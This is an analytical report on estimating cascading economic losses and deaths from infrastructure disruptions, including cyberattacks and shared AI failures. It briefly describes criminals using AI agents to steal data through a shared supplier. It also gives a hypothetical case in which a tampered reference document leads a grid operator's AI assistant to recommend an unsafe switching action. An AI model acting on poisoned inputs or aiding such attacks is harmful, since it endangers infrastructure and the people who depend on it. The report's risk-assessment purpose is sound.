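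If the 300 clients used 300 different hosting companies, each with the same 1 percent chance of failing, independently of the others, the expected payout would still be $600,000. But the insurer would pay for about three failures in a typical year, and a $60 million year would practically never happen. In a simulation of 10,000 years, the shared company would produce about 100 such years, and only the exceedance curve would show this difference between the two cases.

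An AI assessor could reuse the first three steps but should leave out the policy terms, because a limit on the payout doesn't reduce the harm. The second step also needs to go further, because it finds the clients that depend on the hosting company but includes those clients' own customers only if the customers are insured against a supplier's failure.

### A blackout in the north-eastern United States

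In Lloyd's *Business Blackout* (2015), the London insurance market and the Cambridge Centre for Risk Studies worked through an invented attack on the American grid. The attackers damage 50 large generators, and 93 million people in 15 states and Washington DC lose power. About half the area has electricity again within three days, but some places wait two weeks. Two harsher variants have longer outages, and the worst also has twice as many damaged generators:

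| | Standard | Longer | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Damaged generators | 50 | 50 | 100 |
| Time until 90% have power again | 2 weeks | 3 weeks | 4 weeks |
| Equivalent days without any power in the region | 3.78 | 8.08 | 13.83 |
| Lost electricity sales | $1.15 billion | $2.46 billion | $4.21 billion |
| "Direct" losses across all sectors | $60.9 billion | $130.2 billion | $222.8 billion |
| Lost GDP over five years | $243 billion | $544 billion | $1,024 billion |
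| Insurance payouts | $21.4 billion | $40.0 billion | $71.1 billion |

Dividing lost GDP by "direct" losses gives multipliers of 4.0, 4.2 and 4.6. But Lloyd's counts the loss of a shop that closes during the power cut as direct. If the power companies are the systems first hit, that loss is second-order. Insurers would pay those companies about $4.5 billion in the standard variant. Using that payout as the direct loss would raise the variant's multiplier to about 55.

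The two totals also come from separate calculations. For the "direct" losses, the Cambridge researchers put a value on each sector's missing electricity. This works out at $16.1 billion per full day without power in all three variants, even though they write that each further unit of lost electricity costs less. The standard variant's losses are about 53 times the lost electricity sales. In the simulated Los Angeles blackout, that ratio was about 80 if businesses did not adapt and 11 if they did.

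For the GDP figure, the researchers assumed that exports from the region stop during the outage and that consumption and labour productivity fall by half. Averaged over a quarter, those two falls lower national consumption and productivity by 0.61 percent each. The researchers entered these shocks and a 5 percent fall in confidence into a model of the whole economy. A loss of 0.61 percent of a quarter's output would have been about $27 billion at the time, so most of the $243 billion probably comes from the slow recovery and the assumed fall in confidence. Confidence is also the hardest of these inputs to check, and it falls by 20 percent in the extreme variant.

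Insurers would cover less than a tenth of the standard loss. Almost half of their payouts, $10.5 billion, would go to companies that lost power. Another $3.7 billion would go to companies outside the blackout, for losses such as missing supplies. An insurer that looked only at its policies for power companies would therefore miss most of its exposure.

All these losses are conditional on the attack succeeding. Lloyd's calls the scenario improbable but places it "within" the 1-in-200-year standard for events that insurers must be able to survive. If that means a yearly probability of 0.5 percent, the expected loss is about $1.2 billion a year. Control Global's *The technical limitations of the Lloyd's Cyber report* says the study is important for insurers but that the technical side of the attack is "too flawed to be used". This objection weakens the probability estimate more than the conditional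 loss estimate, because the economic calculation would hardly change if something else damaged the same 50 generators for as long.

### An attack on a payments system

Lloyd's (2023) published a scenario in which attackers disrupt a major payments system, under the headline "Global economy exposed to $3.5trn from major cyber attack". The $3.5 trillion is the world output that would be lost over five years if the attack happened, averaged over three levels of severity. The United States would lose $1.1 trillion of it, China $470 billion and Japan $200 billion. Weighting each level's loss by its probability gives an expected loss of $140 billion, one twenty-fifth of the headline figure.

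Lloyd's gives the mildest version a probability of 3.32 percent and a loss of $2.2 trillion. The extreme version has a probability of 0.12 percent and a loss of $16 trillion. For the middle version, with a probability of 0.5 percent, the published average implies a loss of roughly $9 trillion. If the three versions are separate outcomes, they give a rough exceedance curve:

| Loss of at least | Probability |
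|---|---|
| $2.2 trillion | 3.94% |
| About $9 trillion | 0.62% |
| $16 trillion | 0.12% |

The period these probabilities cover is unclear. Lloyd's describes them as the chance of an attack in the next five years, but it also calls the mildest version a 1-in-30-year event. An event with a 1-in-30 chance each year has about a 16 percent chance of happening within five years, not 3.32 percent. The expected loss is $140 billion a year if the percentages are yearly, or $28 billion a year if they cover five years.

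The announcement does not separate the payments system's own loss from everyone else's, so it gives no multiplier. The conditional loss is still useful for estimating AI risk, because an assessor can combine it with a different probability. Neither scenario includes AI. If a new model raised the yearly chance of the 2015 grid attack from 0.5 to 0.6 percent, it would add $243 million a year to the expected loss, provided the model did not also help attackers damage more generators.

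### AI's part in present losses

Attackers already use AI, but there is little evidence of what those attacks cost. CSIS expects AI to multiply losses but doesn't estimate by how much, and it considers most companies' reported costs too low. It argues that small and foreign companies may suffer most because AI companies have reserved their best defensive models for large organisations. An attack on a small company usually harms fewer customers, but the company may be the only supplier of a part they need.

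Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes criminals and spies who used its Claude models between December 2025 and August 2026. In one case, an extortion group broke into a software provider and took data belonging to about 200 of its customer organisations, with AI agents doing nearly all the work. In another, attackers who used Claude took data from thousands of organisations through a single provider. These cases are good evidence that AI-assisted attackers already reach many victims through a shared supplier, but they provide little evidence about lost output, since victims can all keep working after their data is stolen.

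Anthropic says it looks for uplift in the speed, scale and depth of an attack. To estimate the loss caused by that uplift, it would need to know what the same group would have stolen without Claude. It also chose the cases because they were notable and new, so they can't show how common such attacks are.

There is an official account of attacks on infrastructure, but no estimate of the losses. In August 2026, according to the Center for AI Safety's newsletter, the American cybersecurity agency CISA warned that hackers were using AI-generated code against equipment common in water systems, power generation and chemical plants. The newsletter also cites an analysis in which the Foundation for American Innovation argues that AI makes small water facilities worth attacking because hackers can attack many at once. If so, a forecast based on one large failure could miss the harm, and the assessor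 would need to know how many towns could still borrow water or repair crews if their neighbours were also under attack.

### The incidents that nobody studies

Researchers mostly study large attacks. Crosignani and colleagues chose NotPetya because it was the most damaging attack in history at the time, and *Cyberattacks in supply chains* (Zhang, Ba and Li, 2026) examines seven "landmark" incidents. The CMC considers an event only if it could cost more than £100 million, affects several organisations and has enough data available (SC Media UK, *Cyber Events Now Assessed on Severity*), so an attack that harmed only its first victim would not qualify. The CMC completed two assessments in 2025, while Britain's National Cyber Security Centre handled 429 incidents in the year to that August, 204 of them nationally significant (MLex, *UK sees major cyberattacks rise 50% amid warning of reporting,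 oversight gaps*, 2025).

Most incidents are far smaller. In *Quarter Four Cyber Security Insights 2025*, New Zealand's National Cyber Security Centre classed 887 reports as minor and only 4 as significant. Losses in the 308 reports that gave an amount totalled NZ$3.2 million, or about NZ$10,000 each.

Suppose 100 attacks each cause a direct loss of $10 million. Ninety-five harm nobody else, and five have a multiplier of 5. The total loss is $1.2 billion, so the overall multiplier is 1.2. A researcher who studied only the five would report 5. Applying that figure to the 128 small-business ransomware attacks a year in SaferAI's baseline would probably greatly overstate their total cost.

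The data can also bias estimates of knock-on losses downward. New Zealand's figures cover only direct losses, so they can't rule out knock-on losses from small attacks. No recorded attack has matched the scale of either Lloyd's scenario, so even the largest measured cases may be a poor guide to the losses that matter most for catastrophic risk.

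## Counting the deaths that follow a disruption

Deaths are harder to trace to a disruption than financial losses are. If a blackout closes a dialysis clinic and a patient dies a week later, the death certificate may list only kidney failure. This matters for safety thresholds based on death counts, such as California's, which is more than 50 people dead or seriously injured.

### Death certificates and excess deaths

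Officials usually count the deaths that a doctor or medical examiner has attributed to the disaster. The records identify each person and the cause of death, but the count misses every death whose link to the disaster nobody recorded.

An estimate of excess deaths doesn't depend on such records. If a region normally has 1,000 deaths in a fortnight and 1,080 people die in the fortnight after a blackout, the excess is 80. This includes the heart attack that nobody connected to the blackout, but it can't show which 80 people would otherwise have lived. It also depends on several choices:

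- **Baseline.** If the analyst uses last year's figure, and a bad flu season had raised it to 1,040, the excess falls to 40.
- **Period.** If 50 of the 80 were so ill that they would have died within the next month anyway, the excess over six weeks is only 30. Epidemiologists call this "harvesting".
- **Migration.** If 5 percent of residents of all ages left before the fortnight began, only 950 deaths were to be expected, and the excess rises to 130.

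The number of deaths in a period also varies by chance, typically by about its square root. For 1,000 deaths, that is about 32, so chance could easily explain an excess of less than about 60.

### Hurricane Maria

Hurricane Maria hit Puerto Rico on 20 September 2017. In early December, the official death count was 64. According to *Use of death counts from vital statistics to calculate excess deaths*, the count included only deaths whose certificates recorded the hurricane as a cause. The island's forensic institute also had to confirm each death, which meant bringing the body to San Juan or sending an examiner to it. Most doctors had no formal training in completing death certificates. George Washington University's *Ascertainment of the Estimated Excess Mortality from Hurricane María in Puerto Rico* found through interviews that some doctors didn't want to blame the hurricane because the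 judgement seemed subjective or because they feared liability.

The university's team modelled deaths from July 2010 to August 2017 by age, sex, season and local level of development, and projected them forward. It estimated 2,975 excess deaths by the end of February 2018. The estimate depends heavily on migration, because the population fell by about 8 percent in five months. When the team ignored the departures, it estimated only about 1,200 excess deaths. An error in the migration figures could therefore matter more than the statistical error. The ages of those who left also matter, because a young person's departure hardly changes the expected number of deaths.

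For *Mortality in Puerto Rico after Hurricane Maria*, Kishore, Marqués and colleagues (2018) visited 3,299 randomly chosen households and asked who had died, instead of using death certificates. The households reported 38 deaths between the hurricane and the end of the year, an annual rate of 14.3 per 1,000 people. The rate in the same months of 2016 was about 8.8, and the difference implies 4,645 excess deaths. The median age of those who had left and not returned was 25, compared with 50 for those who had stayed or died.

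With only 38 deaths, the true death rate could be anywhere from 9.8 to 18.9. Subtracting 8.8 leaves an excess of 1.0 to 10.1, so an uncertainty of about a third in the death rate becomes a tenfold range in the excess.

A simpler method is to subtract the previous year's deaths, as in *Excess mortality and associated community risk factors related to hurricane Maria*. The estimates compare as follows:

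| Method | Period | Deaths | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certificates that mention the hurricane | To December 2017 | 64 | – |
| Registered deaths minus the previous year's | 13 September to 31 March | 1,650 | – |
| Model that allows for migration (George Washington University) | September to February | 2,975 | 2,658–3,290 |
| Household survey (Kishore and colleagues) | 20 September to 31 December | 4,645 | 793–8,498 |

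The survey's interval contains both of the other excess estimates. Kishore and colleagues think 4,645 is probably too low, because their survey couldn't count people who had lived alone and died. The university's estimate is more precise, and Puerto Rico's governor adopted it as the official toll in August 2018, according to Axios' *Hurricane Maria's official death count raised to 2,975 after study* (2018). That figure covers only the island, and *Mortality of Puerto Ricans in the USA post Hurricane Maria* estimates another 514 excess deaths among people of Puerto Rican origin on the mainland.

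Households in the survey went without electricity for 84 days on average, without water for 68 and without mobile phone coverage for 41. Relatives blamed about a third of the deaths on delayed or interrupted medical care and only about a tenth directly on the hurricane, though nobody could check those judgements.

### Texas, February 2021

In Texas, extreme cold froze equipment at gas wells and power stations. To save the grid, operators cut off customers, including gas facilities that supplied the power stations. The Texas Tribune (2021) reported that almost 70 percent of people on the main grid lost power, for an average of 42 hours, and almost half lost water.

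The official death count from Texas' February winter storms was 57 in mid-March and 111 ten days later, according to CBS News' *111 Deaths Now Attributed To Texas' Winter Storms In February*. The final report, published on New Year's Eve, put it at 246. Of those people, 161 died of cold, 25 of existing illnesses made worse by problems such as interrupted dialysis or oxygen, 22 on icy roads, 19 of carbon monoxide poisoning, 10 in fires and 9 from falls and other injuries, according to Insurance Journal (2022).

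The state classed 148 of these deaths as direct, 92 as indirect and 6 as possible (The Texas Tribune, 2022). "Direct" meant directly caused by the storm, so a person who froze at home could count as a direct death. If the analysis starts from the grid failure instead, that death is a second-order harm.

BuzzFeed News estimated that 702 more people than expected (range 426 to 978) died in the week ending 20 February alone. That estimate is nearly three times the final official count. KUT (2021) reported that neighbouring states that had the storm but no widespread outages showed no such spike, which suggests that the loss of power, and not just the cold, caused many of the deaths.

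*Association of Power Outage With Mortality and Hospitalizations* separates the effects of storm and outage more carefully, by comparing Florida nursing homes that lost power after Hurricane Irma with homes that kept it. Residents' odds of dying within a week were 24 percent higher in homes that lost power, and their odds of dying within 30 days were 12 percent higher. The outages may not explain all of that difference, since the homes that lost power may have had worse weather.

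### Blackouts without a storm

The August 2003 blackout hit New York without a storm. The epidemiologists Brooke Anderson and Michelle Bell found about 90 excess deaths in the city, a 28 percent increase, according to *Health Effects of Coastal Storms and Flooding in Urban Areas*. They suggested that frail people had to climb stairs because lifts had stopped, that ambulances took longer to come, and that pharmacies were closed. Buildings with more than six floors also lost the pumps that supplied drinking water (*Power Outage Preparedness and Concern among Vulnerable New York City Residents*). The risk of death stayed high for the rest of the month, so the blackout probably did more than hasten deaths by a few days.

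The blackout in Spain and Portugal in April 2025 was less deadly for its size. Officials confirmed seven deaths in Spain and one in Portugal. Konstantinoudis and Riou (2026), in *Excess mortality attributable to the 2025 Iberian Peninsula blackout*, modelled expected deaths from 2010 to 2024 data, allowing for temperature, holidays and Covid-19. Their estimates for Spain depend heavily on the period:

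| Period | Excess deaths in Spain | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Day of the blackout | 14 | −59 to 80 |
| That day and the next two | 167 | 28 to 300 |
| The whole week | 72 | −202 to 319 |

Harvesting could explain why the excess shrinks over the week, but so could chance, because the later days add random variation and probably few deaths from the blackout. Portugal had no clear excess over any of these periods. *Exploring all-cause mortality surveillance during the Iberian Peninsula power outage* (García-García, León-Gómez and colleagues, 2025) gave a similar earlier estimate for Spain of 147 excess deaths over three days, but its interval of −35 to 330 includes zero.

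Studies of other outages also give mixed results. *Heat-related mortality and ambulance transport after a power outage* reports little effect on deaths in the Tokyo area. But another study, cited by Konstantinoudis and Riou, found that deaths rose by about 11 percent in the three days after a typhoon blacked out Tokyo in 2019.

### Ransomware in hospitals

The best evidence on deaths from cyberattacks comes from American hospitals. In the working paper *Hacked to Pieces?*, McGlave, Neprash and Nikpay linked 74 ransomware attacks on 163 hospitals to the records of patients on Medicare, the public insurance that mainly covers people over 65. Hospitals treated 17 to 25 percent fewer patients in the first week of an attack. Comparing death rates before and during an attack would be misleading, because hospitals divert ambulances and so treat a different mix of people. The researchers therefore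 studied patients who were already in hospital when the attack began. These patients are sicker on average than those who have gone home, so the researchers measured how much wider the gap in death rates between the two groups was at attacked hospitals than at others.

In the published version, Neprash and colleagues report that these patients' risk of dying in hospital rose by 1.27 or 1.40 percentage points, depending on the comparison group, from a base of about 3.7 percent. That is an increase of 34 to 38 percent. The standard error for the lower figure implies a range of about 0.4 to 2.1 points. The working paper's estimate for the same comparison was 0.77 points, so the result is sensitive to the details of the analysis. The working paper also found no similar rise in deaths within 30 days, which may mean some patients died only a little sooner than they otherwise would have.

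Neighbouring hospitals took in most of the displaced patients, and the researchers found no rise in deaths there. But an average over all patients can hide harm to those who need help within minutes. *Unveiling Patient-Level Harms and At-Risk Clinical Groups During Hospital Cyberattacks* cites a study of hospitals next to one that was attacked, where the share of cardiac-arrest patients who survived with good brain function fell from 40 to 4.5 percent. One survivor among 22 patients would give 4.5 percent, so that figure may rest on very few people.

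*A retrospective impact analysis of the WannaCry cyberattack on the NHS* (Ghafur, Kristensen and colleagues, 2019) examined the ransomware attack that hit Britain's health service in May 2017. Infected hospitals admitted about 6 percent fewer patients a day, but the study found no difference in deaths. It counted only deaths in emergency departments, and these deaths are rare enough that it could have missed a moderate increase.

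*Impact of primary to secondary care data sharing on care quality* seems to contradict this, because hospitals affected by WannaCry scored about 7 points higher on an index of mortality in 2017. If the average score is 100 and the disruption lasted a week, deaths that week would have had to reach almost five times their usual number to raise the yearly index by 7 points. It is more likely that the hospitals WannaCry infected already differed from the others.

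### Longer and wider outages

Dividing excess deaths by the number of people affected and the time they spent without power gives a rough death rate for each blackout:

| Event | Excess deaths | People affected | Time without power | Deaths per million people per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York, 2003 | 90 | 8 million | Up to 2 days | 6 or more |
| Spain, 2025 | 167 | About 45 million | About 10 hours | 9 |
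| Texas, 2021 | 702 | About 18 million | 42 hours on average | 22 |
| Puerto Rico, 2017 | 2,975 | 3.3 million | At least 84 days on average | 11 or less |

The rates are surprisingly close, but they come from only four events with very uncertain death counts, and the figures for Texas and Puerto Rico also include people killed by the weather itself. In the standard Lloyd's scenario, 93 million people lose power for the equivalent of 3.78 days. At 10 deaths per million people per day, that would cause about 3,500 deaths, though the true figure could easily be half or twice that.

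An assessor should not extend this rate to a year-long national blackout. Doing so would give fewer than 4 deaths per 1,000 people, less than half the number who die in an ordinary year. That seems too low for a country that may have run out of fuel, clean water and food. Puerto Rico received supplies and repair crews from outside, and George Washington University's *Poor and Elderly Puerto Ricans Faced a Persistent Risk of Dying* reports that 241,251 people left the island. If a whole continent lost power, people might have no outside help and nowhere to go.

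No modern country has lost its infrastructure on a large scale, so the few studies of such a loss have to rely on assumptions about how much farmers could grow without fuel or fertiliser, how much food would reach cities, and how people would share it. In a country of 100 million with 80 percent of the food it needs, most people will probably survive if everyone eats a fifth less, but if 80 million people eat normally, the other 20 million will starve. The estimated death toll in this example depends almost entirely on the assumption about rationing.

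### When a disruption passes 50 deaths

Officials had named only seven victims in Spain when Konstantinoudis and Riou published their estimate, almost 15 months after the blackout. If the uncertainty in that estimate follows a bell curve, the chance that there were more than 50 excess deaths is about 95 percent for the three-day period but only about 57 percent for the whole week. If an AI model caused a blackout like this, whether it met a threshold of 50 deaths might therefore depend on which period the analyst chose. A court could not use either estimate to identify the other victims.

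Fifty excess deaths are also easier to detect in a city than in a country. New York would normally have had about 320 deaths during the 2003 blackout, with a chance variation of about 18, so an excess of 50 would stand out. García-García and colleagues' figures imply about 3,500 expected deaths in Spain over three days, with a chance variation of about 60, so an excess of 50 across the country could not be distinguished from chance.

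California's single-incident rule could exclude deaths from hospital attacks, as well as many small break-ins. According to the security company Paubox, an earlier version of the American study estimated that ransomware killed between 42 and 67 Medicare patients from 2016 to 2021. That is less than one death per attack, though the total for patients of all ages would be higher. If an AI model helped criminals attack ten times as many hospitals, hundreds more people could die.

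## AI systems as a shared point of failure

In the cases so far, AI's only role is to help an attacker cause the first failure. AI can also link systems that used to fail separately. If a region's power, gas and water companies all come to rely on the same model, a fault in it could disrupt all three at once, even if they share no pipes, cables or staff.

The simplest link between companies is a shared AI provider. When the provider goes offline, every company that depends on it loses the service. The companies may not know they share a provider, because each may have bought a different product built on the same model. *SoK* (Thapa, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues, 2026), a review from Australia's national science agency CSIRO, cites a complaint that vendors don't disclose where the models inside their products come from.

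Different models can also make the same mistake if they learned from the same data. Suppose a widely copied manual lists the steps for restarting a certain kind of pump in the wrong order. Two models trained on it could give the water company and the hospital the same bad advice, even with no attack or outage.

Some decisions do harm only because many companies make them at the same time. Stocking up on diesel before a storm is sensible for one cannery, but if every factory in the region does so on the advice of the same AI model, there may be none left for the hospital.

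AI can also act before anyone has time to stop it. Thapa and colleagues contrast physical failures that spread over hours and give operators time to respond with AI decisions that take effect at machine speed. This slightly overstates the difference, since automatic equipment already works that fast, as the 2025 blackout in Spain showed. AI might bring the same speed to decisions that people still make, such as which power stations to run.

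### The arithmetic of a shared cause

Suppose ten operators each have a 1 percent chance of failing in a given year. If the failures are independent, the chance that all ten fail in the same year is 0.01¹⁰, or 10⁻²⁰, which in practice means never. Nuclear engineers learned to distrust such figures for backup equipment, because identical pumps can share a design flaw or a careless maintenance crew. In the 1970s they began to use the beta-factor model. It assumes that a fraction β of each component's failures have a cause that hits every component at once:

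probability that all fail ≈ β × q

Here q is each operator's yearly probability of failure. With q at 1 percent, the results are:

| β | Chance that all ten fail in a year |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1 in 10²⁰ |
| 0.1% | 1 in 100,000 |
| 1% | 1 in 10,000 |
| 10% | 1 in 1,000 |
| 100% | 1 in 100 |

Even a β of 0.1 percent makes a joint failure a million billion times as likely as it would be with independent failures. The number of operators hardly matters, since at a β of 10 percent, a hundred operators would also all fail about once in 1,000 years. Extra backups therefore give no protection against a cause they share. As with the insurer's clients that share a hosting company, a higher β makes failures happen together more often without changing their average number.

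AI's contribution to β can't exceed its share of all failures. If a fifth of an operator's failures involve its AI model, and half of those come from faults in the model itself rather than from how the operator set it up, then a model that every operator uses adds 10 percentage points to β.

The beta-factor model is crude because it treats a shared cause as affecting either every operator or none. If only four of the ten operators use the same AI model, a fault in it would directly stop at most those four. Market shares give a rough idea of how far a fault could reach. If four models have 40, 30, 20 and 10 percent of the market, the chance that two randomly chosen operators use the same one is 0.4² + 0.3² + 0.2² + 0.1², or 30 percent.

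Measured figures on reliance on the same AI suppliers are scarce for infrastructure, but a survey published by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority in 2024 provides some for British finance. The three most frequently named suppliers in each category accounted for 44 percent of all the AI model suppliers that firms named and 73 percent of the cloud suppliers. The survey counted how often firms named a supplier, which is only a loose guide to how much losing it would disrupt them.

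### When different models make the same mistake

Researchers have measured how often language models share errors, though not to estimate β. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on about 14,000 multiple-choice questions, each with three wrong options. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time on average; picking at random among the wrong options would give 33 percent. In a larger set of 349 models, where most questions had ten options, two wrong models chose the same answer 42 percent of the time on average, compared with 13 percent at random.

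One pair of models, from Google and the company Writer, gave the same wrong answer to 99.9 percent of the questions that both got wrong. Kim and colleagues knew of no public link between the two. An operator that used one to check the other would have caught almost none of its errors.

These percentages cover only questions that both models got wrong, so they are not values of β. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) allows a closer estimate of β. The most accurate of 15 models got 9.5 percent of the questions wrong, and all 15 were wrong on 1.6 percent. Every model therefore shared about 17 percent of the best model's errors, which corresponds to a β of 0.17. A majority vote was wrong 15.7 percent of the time, more often than the best model alone, because models that failed on a question usually chose the same wrong answer.

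In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, Tieman and Markou (2026) looked for pairs of models that fail more independently. They took texts by 38 models and compressed them in pairs, since two texts with similar patterns take up less space when compressed together. They also tested the models on ten unrelated sets of questions. Their score for shared errors is 0 if two models give the same wrong answer only as often as chance predicts, and 1 if they do so whenever either is wrong. The score averaged 0.167 for the most similar pairs and 0.086 for the least similar. When pairs were ranked by how close their texts were in meaning instead, the two averages were almost the same (0.141 and 0.139).

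An operator might therefore roughly halve the shared errors by choosing a backup model carefully. Buying from a different company isn't enough by itself. Kim and colleagues found that models from the same company share more errors, but so do more accurate models, even when they come from different companies.

Better models could cause fewer joint failures even if they share a larger proportion of their errors. If a model's error rate falls from 10 to 2 percent while the share of its errors common to all models (β) rises from 10 to 30 percent, the share of questions on which all models fail drops from 1 to 0.6 percent.

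Shared errors also make a second opinion less valuable. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions had an average correlation of 0.77, whereas 0.1 to 0.3 is typical for human forecasters. If three forecasters are equally accurate and their errors have a correlation of r, their average forecast is as accurate as that of 3 ÷ (1 + 2r) independent forecasters. That comes to 1.2 for the three models and 2.1 for three people with a correlation of 0.2. The human range comes from earlier research, which may have used easier or harder questions.

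Kim and colleagues also simulated how shared judgements affect job applicants. Twenty employers each interviewed the top quarter of the same applicants. When each employer ranked applicants with a randomly chosen language model, about 20 percent of applicants got no interview, compared with 0.3 percent if employers had chosen at random. Some of those rejected everywhere were presumably weak candidates whom any sensible employer would turn down, so the gap overstates the effect of shared errors.

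Apart from the forecasts and the hiring test, all this evidence comes from exam-style questions, where models often make the same mistake because a wrong answer looks plausible. It is not known whether models that make the same mistakes about Colombian law would also misread the same alarm at a water plant.

### Outages at AI and cloud providers

Outages give more direct evidence. On the morning of 3 September 2026, ChatGPT, Claude and Grok were all down at once, an unusual event, as Walker (2026) noted in *Widespread AI outage underway*. The companies gave different explanations, according to Xinhua's *Major U.S. AI platforms hit by near-simultaneous outages* (2026). OpenAI blamed a routing error that began at about 7:43 Pacific time, and had a fix in place by 8:17. Anthropic reported an infrastructure problem whose effects ended by 9:16. SpaceXAI, which makes Grok, had an outage at its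 Memphis data centre, and some of its services were disrupted for about three and a half hours.

ChatGPT and two other AI services would rarely all be down at once by chance. Outage.Report's *Is ChatGPT down?*, a page that tracks users' complaints, listed 22 ChatGPT incidents in the previous 12 months, averaging about an hour each, so ChatGPT was down about 0.26 percent of the time. If the other two services had the same record and all outages were independent, all three would be down together about once in 2,300 years. If each service had five times as many outages, it would happen about once in 18 years. The true interval is probably shorter, because outages are more likely at busy times of day and when engineers are making changes.

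The outages could have had a common cause. Bell (2026) reported in *SpaceXAI apologizes for outage that affected Grok and other 'compute partners'* that SpaceXAI apologised to its "compute partners". If a rival was running part of its service in Memphis, one fault could have hit both services. The outages could also have cascaded, if people who couldn't reach one chatbot overloaded another. Xinhua found no public confirmation of a common cause.

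In November 2025, a fault at Cloudflare, a company that handles traffic for many websites, made ChatGPT and many unrelated sites hard to reach for about three hours. The fault began with an oversized file of inputs for a machine-learning system that detects bots.

If one or two of ChatGPT's 22 incidents had a cause that also hit its rivals, β for AI outages would be about 5 to 9 percent. With so few incidents, the true figure could be from under 1 to almost 30 percent. AI companies could narrow that range by publishing the cause of each outage and naming any outside supplier involved.

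An outage is also the easiest kind of AI failure to notice. A model that stays online and gives bad advice to every customer could do harm for days before anyone saw the pattern. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) warns of attacks in which AI services appear to work well while malicious code spreads through their shared infrastructure. ARI argues that no company can defend against this alone. It wants the American government to designate AI as critical infrastructure, according to SC Media's *Report calls for AI sector to be designated critical infrastructure* (2026), and sees the concentration of leading AI companies and computing power in the United States as a weakness.

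### AI in critical infrastructure

The August 2026 CSIRO review covers how AI changes infrastructure security, including how failures spread. Thapa and colleagues kept 226 sources and sorted them into five overlapping topics. They assigned 157 to new abilities for attackers and defenders, but only 23 to failures that spread between systems. Company safety frameworks have a similar imbalance, as they also concentrate on the start of a disaster.

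The review describes four ways AI can affect a cascade. AI can add software links to existing interdependencies, make the cascade spread faster, or expose many operators to one compromised model. Protective AI systems can also make a disturbance worse, for example if two of them keep reacting to each other.

Thapa and colleagues call the evidence on spreading failures "comparatively sparse" and don't count how many of the 23 sources are empirical. For the danger of shared models, they cite a review of security for AI agents and a threat model, rather than an incident. In their main example, which is also hypothetical, an attacker tampers with a document that a grid operator's AI assistant consults, and the assistant recommends a plausible but unsafe switching action. A tired operator accepts it, and other software reuses the same false information. Each step is believable, but they give no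 probability for any of them.

The small number of sources doesn't mean such cascades are rare. Thapa and colleagues point out that their counts measure what researchers have written about, and that cascades between sectors are hard to observe. Their search also ended in January 2026, before the September outages.

Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky argue in *Load-Bearing* (Carnegie Endowment, 3 December 2026) that AI in the United States is becoming essential to running the power grid, keeping transport safe and protecting communications faster than operators can make it safe to rely on. They compare this with the 1990s, when utilities began connecting their systems to the internet and exposed themselves to cyberattacks that they are still struggling with. The comparison is a good reason to act early, before AI systems become expensive to change, but it can't show how large the risk is.

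Pendleton and colleagues also point out that AI itself needs electricity, water and telecommunications, so AI and the infrastructure it helps run depend on each other. If the invented power company's AI runs in a data centre on the same grid, a long blackout could disable it when engineers need it to restore power. When Italy's control centre lost its data in 2003, staff could still operate switches by hand because they knew how. Pendleton and colleagues expect AI to replace some human labour, which would leave fewer people able to take over when it fails.

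### Herding in financial markets

In finance, regulators worry most about many firms making the same decision. If a hundred funds sell the same asset at once, its price falls, which can force others to sell too. The Financial Stability Board, which the G20 set up after the 2008 crisis, warned in November 2024 that common AI models and data could make firms' trading, lending and pricing more alike. The Bank of England raised a similar concern in April 2025. Neither institution estimated how much AI had caused firms to act alike.

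The International Monetary Fund reported in October 2024 that exchange-traded funds run with AI replaced their holdings about once a month, while a typical actively managed share fund took more than a year. Some AI funds traded even more during the market turmoil of March 2020. But frequent trading isn't necessarily herding, since one fund may be buying what another sells.

In a 2025 experiment, the Federal Reserve economists Anne Lundgaard Hansen and Seung Jung Lee had language models repeat classic studies of herding among human traders. The models relied more on their private information than people had and were less likely to follow the crowd. They did herd in some versions, when the instructions explicitly guided them towards profitable decisions. The result is encouraging, but in a real market, ten funds that use the same model and news service may all receive the same information,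 and would then trade alike without copying one another.

The FSB has since become more concerned about attacks. In August 2026, *FSB Chair's letter to G20 Finance Ministers and Central Bank Governors* (Bailey, 2026) warned that markets were vulnerable to a disorderly correction. But *Cyber risk from frontier AI poses 'most immediate concern'* (Martin, 2026) reports that the "most immediate concern" was cyber risk from advanced AI. Bailey asked financial firms and their technology suppliers to prepare for "simultaneous disruption across multiple firms or shared technology dependencies", which would include common-cause failures.

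*FSB releases guidance for responsible AI adoption* (Lai, 2026) reports that the FSB followed this in October with 12 sound practices for using AI. Firms should set triggers at which an AI system has to request human approval, according to a Chinese news brief, CFi.CN's *FSB警告自主AI风险上升 金融机构须强化人类监督* (2026). That would work for a large loan, but a market can crash before anyone responds to the request. In the American "flash crash" of May 2010, share prices plunged and largely recovered within about half an hour. An automatic five-second pause in futures trading helped to stop the fall, so a built-in limit can work where human approval would be too slow.

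### Fewer failures or larger ones

AI can also prevent or shorten failures. Thapa and colleagues list defensive uses such as sorting alerts, investigating anomalies and deciding which software flaws to fix first. An AI system might have prevented Italy's 2003 blackout by immediately showing the Swiss operators how little time they had and suggesting that the Italian pumps be switched off.

AI could also reduce β. Operators who now follow the same written procedure might instead get AI advice suited to their own equipment, and an independent model might detect a flaw in software that they all use. A fair comparison also has to account for the causes of failure that operators already share without AI, such as the faulty update behind the CrowdStrike outage.

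Suppose that AI halves each operator's yearly chance of failure but raises β from 1 to 10 percent:

| | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that a given operator fails | 1% | 0.5% |
| β | 1% | 10% |
| Separate failures a year among ten operators | 0.099 | 0.045 |
| Chance that all ten fail together | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 2,000 |

If each separate failure costs $70 million, as the attack on the invented power company did, AI saves about $3.8 million a year on those failures but raises the yearly chance of a joint failure by 0.04 percentage points. AI therefore does more harm than good if a joint failure costs more than about $9.5 billion. Ten separate failures would cost only $700 million, but ten neighbouring power companies failing together might well cost more than $9.5 billion, because none could lend the others electricity or repair crews. The cost would probably stay below that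 threshold if the ten companies were on different continents.

Researchers could measure the savings within a few years by recording how often operators fail and how long they take to recover, then comparing those that adopt AI with similar ones that don't. Thapa and colleagues recommend timing an incident from its start until someone contains it, since a quick alert is of little use if approval takes an hour.

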